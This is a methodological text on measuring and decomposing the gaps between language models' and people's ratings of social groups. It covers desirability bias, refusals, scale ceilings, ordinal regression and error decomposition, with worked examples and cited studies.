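A researcher who wants to measure the effect of training on ratings needs four averages over the same groups: people's, the base model's, the chat-tuned model's with the base model's prompt, and the chat-tuned model's with its usual prompt. The offset is then the sum of three steps:

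offset = (base − people) + (chat-tuned with base prompt − base) + (chat-tuned with usual prompt − chat-tuned with base prompt)

Suppose the four averages are 3.0, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5. The offset of 0.5 is then the sum of −0.1 from the base model, +0.4 from assistant training and +0.2 from the change of prompt. Because the base model's contribution is negative, favourable training text would explain none of the rise.

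The calculation fails if the base model cannot do the task. In the money experiment, 191 of the base model's 4,626 ratings repeated the amount in the prompt. A base model that answers almost at random will give every group a similar average, which looks like compression. Before using its ratings, researchers should check that two separate sets of runs put the groups in about the same order.

### Socially desirable answering

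People often give survey answers that they expect others to approve of, especially when they feel judged. Models may do something similar, perhaps because of assistant training, so this cause overlaps with the previous one. But socially desirable answering should increase when the prompt reveals that it is a test, while the shift should be much the same in any prompt if training simply made the model kinder.

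Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested this with a 100-item personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. They varied how many questions the model saw at once, starting a new session for each batch. As the batch grew from 1 question to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits:

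| Trait | 1 question at a time | 20 at a time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 |

The average change of 0.82 points equals 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. All eight models shifted in the same direction, but the size of the change between 1 and 10 questions ranged from 0.12 points for Llama 2 to 0.71 for GPT-4. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five questions.

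In a personality test the model rates itself, whereas in a group survey it rates others, so these effect sizes do not carry over to group surveys. Salecha and colleagues expect similar results from other well-known questionnaires, but perhaps not from obscure ones or those with less obviously desirable answers. Ratings of warmth and competence do have an obviously desirable end.

Showing more questions at once also lets the model compare them. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, this reduced the positive skew. When GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts in one prompt, gains no longer outweighed losses, and in Kimi K2.5 losses slightly outweighed gains. When each amount was rated alone, even small sums received strong ratings, so the ratings were close together. Rating the amounts side by side made the ratings almost proportional to the money.

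In Ostrow and Lopez's survey, each person answered questions about all seven groups, but the models rated each group in a separate prompt. If ratings of groups behave like ratings of sums of money, that difference could contribute to both the higher ratings and the compression. To test for socially desirable answering without adding comparisons, a researcher can keep one group per prompt and add a sentence saying that the survey is about stereotypes, so that any rise in the ratings would come from that sentence.

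In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. They had three chat-tuned models answer ten political and social questions as 5,441 simulated respondents, with characteristics drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies. For each of the nine questions that had a socially desirable answer, a desirability gap from −1 to +1 measured how much more the models' answers leaned towards it than people's did. The gap averaged +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and +0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

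The table gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and how much each of several wordings changed it. A negative change means the answers moved closer to people's, and an asterisk marks changes whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
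| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reverse-worded (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Told to reason objectively | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Told to be sincere, with no judgement | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Asking "how would this respondent answer" instead of "what do you think" worked best, but removed only about a fifth of the gap in two models and none in the third. The appeal to sincerity, which survey researchers use to put people at ease, made GPT-4.1 mini's answers less like people's. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the appeal may draw attention to being judged, but they did not test this.

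On every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so part of the gap may be political. Questions about how society views a group already partly apply the best remedy, which is to avoid asking for the model's own opinion, but the model's ratings are still higher than people's.

### Favourable words, refusals and answer formats

Surveys about social groups often cover only good qualities. Ostrow and Lopez did this partly to follow earlier surveys and partly because models in their pilot tests often refused to rate groups on unfavourable qualities. In a separate task, people could also describe a group with opposites such as "cold", but they left these out for the models, which generally refused to use them. Comparisons made this way therefore leave out the kind of answer the models avoid.

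With only favourable words, a model that thinks well of a group looks the same as one that tends to choose high numbers. Reverse-worded items can separate the two. Suppose a model adds a points to every answer, whatever the word, and would otherwise rate a group t for "warm". Its answer for "warm" is t + a. If "cold" is an exact opposite on a scale from 1 to 5, its answer for "cold" is 6 − t + a, and subtracting that from 6 gives t − a. The average of the two scores is t, and half their difference is a. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

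| | "Warm" | "Cold" | 6 − "cold" | Average (t) | Half the difference (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| People | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Model minus people | 0.7 | | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On "warm" alone, the offset would be 0.7. A stronger tendency to give high numbers accounts for 0.2 of this, and a more favourable view accounts for the other 0.5. The more favourable view raises "warm" ratings and lowers "cold" ratings, so its effect remains when the "cold" ratings are reversed.

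The personality study's results allow a rough version of this calculation. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points with only positively worded items and 0.37 with only reverse-worded ones. The midpoint, about 0.57, is the part that does not depend on the wording's direction, so about three quarters of the 0.76-point shift would remain in a balanced questionnaire. This assumes that a model treats an item and its reversal as exact opposites, which Salecha and colleagues doubt.

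Writing a true opposite can be difficult. Chapala and colleagues wanted to reverse a question about families in which the man works and the woman looks after the home. Their version described couples who share both tasks, which is not the opposite opinion. All three models' answers moved much further from people's answers. Single adjectives are easier to reverse than whole situations, but a negated adjective such as "not competitive" may still be a compliment.

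Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and in people it shifts answers by around 10 percent. Braun (2025) tested five models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The models either chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or answered yes or no to a question such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" In English, every model rejected the statement more often when answering yes or no than when choosing between labels. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

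Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts for "Do you disagree?" fit better with the models rejecting the statement more often when they answer yes or no than when they choose between labels. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that question, which accept the statement, with the number of times the model rejected the statement when choosing between labels. Out of 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o rejected the statement 1,265 times when choosing between labels, 2,145 times by answering "no" to a plain question and 1,918 times by answering "yes" to "Do you disagree?" The other four models also rejected it more often under both yes/no wordings.

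Neither reading resembles human agreement bias. If models treat statements about groups the same way, asking whether they agree that a group is warm should lower the ratings, not raise them. Agreement bias is therefore a weak explanation for the offset, although judging a contract clause is a very different task from rating a group from 1 to 5.

Refusals can raise a model's average rating, because the prompts it refuses may be the ones that would have drawn low ratings. Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in Ostrow and Lopez's pilot tests, so they turned off its safety settings for the main survey. They saw little difference in its answers to the prompts it had already been answering, but this cannot show how it would have answered the ones it refused. In the main survey, refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group.

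The share of prompts a model refuses limits how much refusals could have shifted its average rating. If a model refuses a share q of the prompts and its other ratings average m, its average on a five-point scale would have been between (1 − q)m + q and (1 − q)m + 5q had it answered every prompt. With 20 percent refusals and an average of 3.6, the range is 3.08 to 3.88. If the human average is 3.1, refusals alone could account for the whole offset. Instructions meant to keep a model on task can make the problem worse. Lyman and colleagues told chat-tuned models not to editorialise or answer as an AI assistant, which reduced the commentary but increased refusals.

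The answer format also affects how biased a model appears. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same questions as multiple choice, as statements with an agreement scale and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers, partly because all three models more often avoided committing to an answer when they could write freely.

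Agreement scales hid some of the bias. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, the models seldom chose the middle of the scale, although people might. They gave strong answers in both directions, which nearly cancelled out in the average. A group's average of 3 could likewise come from ten 3s or from five 1s and five 5s, so anyone comparing averages should also look at the individual answers.

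The answer format also changed which model's answers were closest to people's. On 158 survey questions about gender, Mistral 7B was the closest in multiple choice and open answers but the furthest on agreement scales, and Gemma 12B was the reverse. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that their way of converting scale answers partly explains the better match on scales. The order of the multiple-choice options and the number of points on the scale also changed the results, while reversing the direction of the scale mattered less. A group comparison is safer if the offset appears in at least two formats and people also answered in both.

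### When the human ratings are too low

A question about society's view asks people to estimate what others think, and their estimates can be wrong. Ostrow and Lopez compare this to the way people overestimate the risk of a plane crash after one has been in the news. They suggest that heavy and polarised coverage of sexual and gender minorities in the summer of 2024 may have distorted their respondents' picture of how society sees these groups. They did not measure this, but if the respondents overestimated society's hostility, a model could give higher ratings than they did and be more accurate.

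Asking people for their own views as well would show how large this error might be. The offset then has two parts:

offset = (model − people's own view) + (people's own view − people's estimate of society's view)

Suppose people estimate society's view at 2.9, their own views average 3.5, and the model estimates society's view at 3.4. The model's estimate is 0.5 above people's estimate but only 0.1 below their own views, so most of the offset comes from the 0.6 gap between what people think and what they believe others think. This comparison requires a sample that represents the society in question. The measured gap is probably too large, because people may hide some of their own prejudice.

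The human benchmark also depends on where and when people were surveyed. A model's training text combines many years and countries, while a survey covers one population at one time. Chapala and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini's simulated respondents with people in several surveys. On gun regulation, the desirability gap changed sign, from +0.05 against the 2020 American survey to −0.03 against the 2024 one. On asylum for refugees, the gap was +0.11 in Germany, +0.17 in the Netherlands and +0.39 in Great Britain. The simulated respondents also changed from survey to survey, so differences in the human answers may not account for all of this variation.

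A researcher can check whether the shift comes from the people sampled by comparing the model's ratings with two human samples from different places or years. If the model's ratings are higher than one sample's but lower than the other's, or if the two samples differ from each other by as much as the model differs from either, the result is weak evidence about the model.

### The order of the checks

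The easiest checks come first because they can account for the whole offset. Testing a base model takes the most work, and its result means little if the original offset came from a mismatched question.

1. **Match the wording.** Give people and the model the same question, scale, trait words and groups, and let both see either one group at a time or all of them together. Ask people for their own view as well as society's. If the offset disappears, the earlier difference came from the question or the human benchmark.
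2. **Balance the items.** Add an opposite for each favourable word, for people and the model alike, and calculate t and a for both. If only a differs, the model tends to choose higher numbers but does not take a more favourable view of the groups.
3. **Log refusals.** Record them for each group and each word, and calculate the highest and lowest averages they allow. If that range includes the human average, find a prompt that the model will answer before going further.
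4. **Vary the framing.** Ask the same questions in the third person, with and without a sentence that reveals the purpose of the survey, and in a second answer format. An offset that grows when the purpose is clear points to socially desirable answering, and one that appears in only one format belongs to that format.
5. **Compare base and chat-tuned versions.** Use several pairs from different families and give both versions the same prompt. An offset already present in the base models points to the training text, and one that appears only in the chat-tuned versions points to assistant training. Where a company does not release its base model, as with GPT-4.1 mini, pairs from other families can only suggest the cause.

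## Checking whether the scale hides differences between groups

A rating scale can make a uniform shift look like compression. When a model rates every group higher on a scale that stops at 5, groups near the top have little room to rise, so the gaps between groups shrink. A slope below 1 may therefore come from the limits of the scale rather than from the model separating the groups less. Researchers often cannot tell which from averages alone, so they also need the individual answers.

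### How a ceiling narrows the gaps

Statisticians explain this effect by assuming that an unbounded latent scale lies behind the limited set of answers. Each group has a position on the latent scale, and random noise moves that position up or down with each rating. Cut points divide the latent scale into one interval per answer. If the cut points for a scale from 1 to 5 are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a latent value of 3.8 becomes a 4, and any value above 4.5 becomes a 5, however far above it lies.

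If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a group at position m has this expected rating:

expected rating = 1 + Φ(m − 1.5) + Φ(m − 2.5) + Φ(m − 3.5) + Φ(m − 4.5)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so each term is the chance that an answer passes one of the cut points. The table shows what happens when two groups, starting at 3 and 4, both move up by the same amount.

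| Latent shift | Latent positions | Expected ratings | Gap | Share of answers that are 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 4 | 3.00 and 3.93 | 0.93 | 7% and 31% |
| +1 | 4 and 5 | 3.93 and 4.62 | 0.69 | 31% and 69% |
| +2 | 5 and 6 | 4.62 and 4.93 | 0.31 | 69% and 93% |

The latent gap is 1 in every row, but the observed gap falls by two thirds. A shift of 1 raises the lower group by 0.93 and the higher group by only 0.69, so a ceiling also makes the uplift uneven. A floor has the same effects when ratings shift downward.

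This kind of ceiling does not explain why GPT-3.5's warmth ratings in Ostrow's thesis spanned only 1.07 points, while people's spanned 1.42. With the cut points and noise used here, raising every group's latent warmth equally, by enough to produce the model's offset, would leave a range of about 1.4, because no group would rise much above 4.

### Answers that a model avoids

A model can also narrow the range at the lower end of the scale, by rarely answering below the midpoint. Suppose three groups have latent positions of 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives a 3 whenever it would otherwise have given a 1 or a 2.

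| Latent position | Rating on the full scale | Rating with no 1s or 2s | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.07 | 3.07 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.38 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 4.00 | +0.07 |

The offset is 0.48 and the slope is 0.50, close to the 0.54 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5's warmth ratings. Avoiding ratings below the midpoint would also fit the ranges in that survey, where people's averages ran from 2 to 4 and the models' from 3 to 4. The models must still have given some 1s or 2s, since a few of their averages were slightly below 3. The same averages could also arise if the groups were closer together on the model's latent scale. A count of the models' 1s and 2s would help to decide between these two explanations.

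Some models avoid both ends of a scale, even when the task has nothing to do with being kind to a group. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 597 clocks drawn by older Americans, a task clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores ranged from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the set contained about 100 drawings for each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s.

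Every drawing had a human reference score, so the narrower range came from the models' scoring, not from the drawings. Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, did not remove the pattern, and neither did removing the clinical terms from the prompt. In group ratings, the same narrowing would raise the lowest ratings and lower the highest, which would reduce the slope but not necessarily produce a positive offset.

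### Rounding by a model that repeats itself

With little or no noise, a model's rating is the group's latent position rounded to the nearest whole number. Groups at 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4 on every run, so a gap of 0.8 disappears. Groups at 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, so a gap of 0.2 becomes a full point.

Rounding can also make a small uniform shift look like a loss of contrast between groups, even when neither group is near the top of the scale. For example, groups at 3.4 and 4.2 round to 3 and 4, but if both rise by 0.2, both round to 4.

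Noise helps reveal differences that rounding would hide. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the groups at 3.6 and 4.4 have expected ratings of 3.57 and 4.25, so an average of many runs would show most of the difference between them. If every run gives the same answer, averaging the runs doesn't help. Using several trait words still helps, provided that the groups' positions differ from word to word, because the rounding errors then partly cancel.

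Studies disagree about how consistently models repeat their ratings. Mahmud and colleagues had 34 models rate each personal profile three times, and differences between runs accounted for less than 4 percent of the variance in a typical model's ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found less stable ratings when models scored chatbot answers. At a temperature of 0.7, at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score over ten runs. Researchers therefore have to measure consistency for the model and questions they are using.

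### A model at the floor

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) contains an extreme example of a floor effect. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman had each done the same task, such as performing surgery or carving up a pig. A "Person X" then said that the man was more likely than the woman to have the matching job, such as doctor or butcher. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. The human ratings came from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues.

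In the butcher scenario, Claude's median rating was 1 and people's was 3.5. The table gives each occupation's mean rating across the four qualities.

| Occupation | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Butcher | 3.48 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

People rated the statement about the doctor 1.20 points below the one about the butcher. Claude's ratings of the two differed by only 0.06, but this is weak evidence that the model treats them alike. In 99.5 percent of its 210 responses about the doctor, Claude gave the lowest score for all four qualities, so those scores could not have been any lower. Claude's mean for the firefighter was higher, so it does not give every occupation a 1.

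In a later experiment with 840 responses, Claude rated the statement about the doctor 1 for both "fair" and "just" every time, even though Vitali and Banaji had set the temperature to 1. Because these ratings never varied, they could not run their planned significance tests on those two qualities. The ratings concern one person's statement, not a social group, but they are further evidence that chat-tuned models do not always avoid low answers.

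### Why half the variation is not half the spread

A standard deviation well below the human one may measure something other than compression. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-item workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees, given each employee's age, role and other details. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to an item was 0.55 times the human figure on work-performance questions and 0.47 times on work-engagement questions.

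These figures measure how much the simulated employees differ from one another on a single question, not how much average ratings differ between groups. A model's answers about each group could vary half as much as people's, and its average ratings could still differ between groups as much as people's do.

The audit's more relevant finding is that models used the ends of the scale less than people did. They gave 22 percentage points fewer answers there and 17 points more at the midpoint. Their average answer was also 0.49 points lower than people's, the opposite of a positive offset. Several models had defaulted to the middle in pilot runs, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told the models to use the full range and not to adjust their answers for social desirability, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

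### Checks that separate the causes

A ceiling, avoidance of low answers and rounding leave different traces in the individual answers:

| Check | Ceiling | Avoiding answers below the midpoint | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in each category | Many 5s | Hardly any 1s or 2s, even for groups that people rate low | Nearly all answers about a group are the same number |
| Spread against mean, item by item | Spread falls as the mean nears 5 | Spread is smallest on items where people give low ratings | No steady pattern |
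| Ties between groups | Mostly at 5 | Mostly at 3 | At any whole number |
| Repeated runs | Averages stay near 5 | Low answers stay rare | Repeats add almost nothing |
| Answers from 0 to 100 | May pile up at 100 | May stay above 50 | Many ties break |
| Probability-weighted scores | Stay near 5 | Little probability on 1 or 2 | Many ties break |

The easiest check is to count the answers in each category, which can reveal differences between models given the same task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Each model's average would have hidden how little the Qwen3 scores could distinguish between solutions.

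For each trait word, a researcher calculates the mean and spread of the ratings across groups and compares the two. In the latent-scale example, the gap between the two groups falls from 0.93 to 0.31 as their mean rises from 3.46 to 4.77. The researcher also needs to compare the model's spread with people's spread on the same word, because people may also see little difference between the groups on some traits.

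Ties matter most when human ratings of the groups clearly differ. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested whether models that scored two chatbot answers separately gave the higher score to the one GPT-4 preferred. Agreement was much higher when ties counted as correct, so many pairs must have received the same score. Likewise, a tie between two groups does not show that the model treats them equally.

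Repeated runs should include changes of wording, since a model may give the same answer every time to one prompt but a different answer when the prompt is reworded. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that item averages moved by 0.05 points between two repeats of the same questionnaire, but by 0.26 points when they switched from Lithuanian to English. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models rated two varieties of Dutch on six attributes from 0 to 100, with eight versions of the instructions and five runs of every prompt, so the design covers both kinds of variation.

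A scale from 0 to 100, or one that allows decimals, lets a model give different ratings to groups that would otherwise tie. People must rate the groups on the same scale, because a finer scale changes the question and could itself change the offset. The researcher should also check which numbers the model uses, since a model that gives only multiples of 10 uses just 11 of the 101 whole numbers on a 0 to 100 scale.

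#### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number before it answers, and some companies let researchers see these probabilities. The probability-weighted score is their average:

weighted score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

p(4) is the model's probability of answering 4, divided by the total probability of the five answers so that the five values sum to 1. Suppose a model puts 40 percent on 3 and 60 percent on 4 for one group, and 60 percent on 4 and 40 percent on 5 for another. The most likely answer is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.6 and 4.4. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) applies the same rule in reverse, representing a true score of 3.7 as 30 percent on 3 and 70 percent on 4.

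*TrustJudge* (2025) argues for this method in general because a single score discards information that a probability-weighted average keeps. Two studies also found that the method works better in practice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), continuous scores outperformed whole-number ones, which often produced ties and missed slight preferences. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), weighting by probability better separated companies on a climate "A List" from other companies. Neither study rated social groups, but both had the same problem of a scale with few possible answers.

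The calculation has practical limits. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning may contain other digits, so the researcher has to identify which one is the rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned only the 20 most likely options, so any rating missing from that list had to be given a small made-up probability. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may already determine the rating, leaving almost all the probability on one number.

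When a company does not release probabilities, a researcher can have the model describe the group in words and use a separate program to place the text on the scale. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, did this for survey answers by measuring how similar each text was to a sample statement for each score. The program matched the expected score in about two thirds of cases, compared with 87 percent when Claude rated the text directly. The program also rounded its weighted average to a whole number. Researchers comparing groups should leave the average unrounded, because rounding brings back the ties.

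None of these scores removes a ceiling. The average of many runs at a temperature of 1 would approach the weighted score, which can never exceed 5.

### Regression for ordered answers

Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the answers only establish an order. Psychologists do this routinely. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for scales of this kind. Every article that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, puts the number of articles at 68.

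*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* demonstrates that this can create a difference where none exists, hide a real one or reverse the order of two groups. Such errors can arise when the answers about one group vary more than those about another. People's answers usually vary more than a model's, so a comparison between the two is especially exposed. The figures below use the same cut points as before:

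| Rater | Latent position of the group | Standard deviation of the noise | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.0 | 1 | 3.93 |
| People | 4.0 | 2 | 3.67 |
| People | 4.3 | 2 | 3.85 |

When people and the model both place a group at 4.0, the model's rating is 0.26 higher only because its answers vary less. The model's rating stays higher even when people place the group 0.3 above where the model does. The effect reverses for groups below the midpoint, so it would largely cancel over a set of groups that people rate around 3 on average, as in Ostrow and Lopez's survey.

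The doctor scenario in Vitali and Banaji's study shows this ambiguity. GPT-4o's mean rating of Person X was lower than people's (1.81 vs. 2.28), but its median was higher (2.00 vs. 1.75). The difference was significant in a test of the means but not in a rank-based test. Vitali and Banaji trust the rank-based test more, because the answers were far from normally distributed and GPT-4o's varied very little.

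Averaging over several questions does not solve the problem, according to *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, and there is no sure way to detect it from the averages. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit regression, a form of ordered-category regression that estimates the latent positions directly:

probability of an answer of k or lower = Φ((cut point k − position of the group) / noise)

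Software searches for the group positions and cut points that best reproduce the share of answers in each category. In the ceiling example, after a shift of 1, the first group gets a 5 in 31 percent of answers and the second in 69 percent. In a normal distribution, those shares place the first group half a standard deviation below the last cut point and the second group half a standard deviation above it. The latent gap is therefore 1, although the average ratings differ by only 0.69. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting such models in R, a free statistics program.

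Researchers cannot tell from the regression alone why a model's ratings are higher. Moving every group up by 1 gives the same predicted answers as moving every cut point down by 1. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish a more favourable view of all the groups from a lower threshold for giving high numbers, unless they assume that people and the model share the same cut points. Reverse-worded items are better evidence of which explanation is right.

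Gaps between groups are also hard to compare across raters. The regression measures gaps relative to the noise in the ratings, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has very little noise. A latent gap of 0.2 in the model's ratings with a noise of 0.1 comes out as 2 units, while a gap of 1 in people's ratings with a noise of 1 comes out as 1 unit. Shared cut points would put both gaps on one scale, but a model that avoids low answers probably does not share people's cut points.

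### The Tobit model for finer scales

The Tobit model suits ratings from 0 to 100. It assumes that the observed rating equals the latent value plus noise, except that anything above 100 becomes 100 and anything below 0 becomes 0. The model uses ratings between the limits as they are, but treats a rating of 100 only as evidence that this sum was at least 100.

For example, suppose two groups have latent positions of 100 and 110, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. Half of the first group's ratings and 69 percent of the second's will be exactly 100. The average ratings will be 92 and 96, so the latent gap of 10 shrinks to 4. With enough ratings, the Tobit model recovers the gap of 10, because the ratings below 100 show the spread of the distribution and the share at 100 shows how much of it lies beyond the limit.

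The Tobit estimate depends on the noise being normally distributed and, in the usual version, equally large for every group. The data can't be used to check the shape of the distribution above 100, because no ratings are recorded there. The Tobit model also corrects only for the limits at the two ends of the scale. If a language model avoids ratings below 50 or rounds to the nearest 10, the Tobit model doesn't adjust for it.

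Neither method can order groups that always get the top rating. If two groups both get a 5 on all 50 runs, any two high enough positions fit the answers equally well. The runs only set a lower limit on each position. If 50 independent runs give no other answer, the true share of other answers is probably below 6 percent, which puts each group at about 6 or higher on the latent scale of the earlier example. One group could be at 6 and the other at 9, and the ratings wouldn't show which was higher. Some software will still report a separate position for each group, but the difference comes from the software's starting assumptions, not from the ratings.

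## Splitting the disagreement into level, spread and order

A model's average ratings can differ from people's in level, in spread and in the order of the groups. Most agreement statistics combine some of these differences and ignore the rest, so the same ratings can look excellent or poor depending on which statistic a researcher reports.

Three invented models rating five invented groups show the differences:

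| Group | People | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

All three models have an offset of 0.8. Model 1 shifts every rating by that amount. Model 2 also compresses the ratings. Model 3 has the same ratings as model 2, but with A and B swapped, and D and E swapped.

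Model 3 gives group E the same rating as people do, but only because three errors cancel. The shift adds 0.8, the compression subtracts 0.6 and the swap subtracts another 0.2. *Chapter 12. Accuracy*, a text on social perception, gives an everyday example of the problem. A man who correctly predicts a sunny day may have checked a good forecast or may simply be an optimist, and we can't tell which from a single prediction.

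### Deriving the three parts

The mean squared difference is the average, over all groups, of the squared gap between the model's rating and the human rating. To split it, write each rating as its own mean plus a deviation from that mean:

model rating − human rating = d + (model deviation − human deviation)

Squaring this and averaging over groups gives d², the average squared difference between the deviations, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean always average zero. Expanding the squared difference between the deviations then gives:

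mean squared difference = d² + (model SD)² + (human SD)² − 2 × correlation × model SD × human SD

SD is the standard deviation across groups, and the correlation is Pearson's, the ordinary kind. Subtracting 2 × model SD × human SD and adding it back turns the last three terms into two that are easier to interpret:

mean squared difference = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × model SD × human SD × (1 − correlation)

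| | Level | Spread | Order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Model 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Model 3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The parts add up only if you calculate the standard deviations by dividing by n, the number of groups. Many programs divide by n − 1 by default. The name "order" is slightly imprecise, because the third part is above zero whenever the relative spacing of the groups differs between the two sets of ratings, even if the groups' order is the same.

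Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, recommend this split for comparing a simulation with measurements. They prefer it to regression because the three parts add up to the total error, while a regression slope isn't directly related to that error. The slope b also depends on both spread and order, so model 3 has a lower slope (0.32) than model 2 (0.40) even though their spread is the same.

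The same calculation on the seven groups in Ostrow's thesis shows that the offset matters much more for warmth than for competence:

| Model and dimension | Total | Level | Spread | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, warmth | 0.375 | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5, warmth | 0.317 | 59% | 4% | 38% |
| LLaMA 2, warmth | 0.232 | 72% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, competence | 0.106 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
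| Gemini 1.5, competence | 0.079 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| LLaMA 2, competence | 0.180 | 18% | 68% | 14% |

LLaMA 2's warmth ratings differ from people's mainly in level, while its competence ratings differ mainly because it separates the groups less. The total disagreement is about the same for both, so reporting only the total would hide the different reasons for it.

### Where the idea comes from

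Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure how well one person understands another. In a typical experiment, a judge predicted how someone else would fill in a questionnaire, and the researcher scored the judge on the gap between the predictions and the real answers. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report better known from its 1955 journal version, showed that this one score contains four components:

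- **Elevation** is the difference between the judge's average prediction and the average real answer.
- **Differential elevation** is the error in predicting which people give higher answers overall.
- **Stereotype accuracy** concerns which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- **Differential accuracy** concerns how each person departs from the general pattern on each question.

When a model gives one rating per group on one dimension, only two of these components remain. Elevation is the offset. Stereotype accuracy, computed over groups instead of questions, is the rest of the error, and Cronbach's formula for it includes the two standard deviations and the correlation.

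Cronbach's main complaint was that researchers gave psychological meanings to scores that mixed several components. Chowdhry and Newcomb had found that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. The score could not show whether the leaders understood their groups better or just used the right part of the percentage scale. Similarly, a model with a large total error may rank the groups as people do but use the wrong part of the scale.

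In a small dataset from Cornell University, eight candidates for interviewing jobs interviewed one another and predicted one another's answers to questions about the interviews. One candidate's predictions of the average answers correlated 0.92 with the real averages, but his stereotype accuracy score was poor because he expected the averages to differ from one another far more than they did. Cronbach uses these data only as an illustration, since eight people are too few to support general conclusions.

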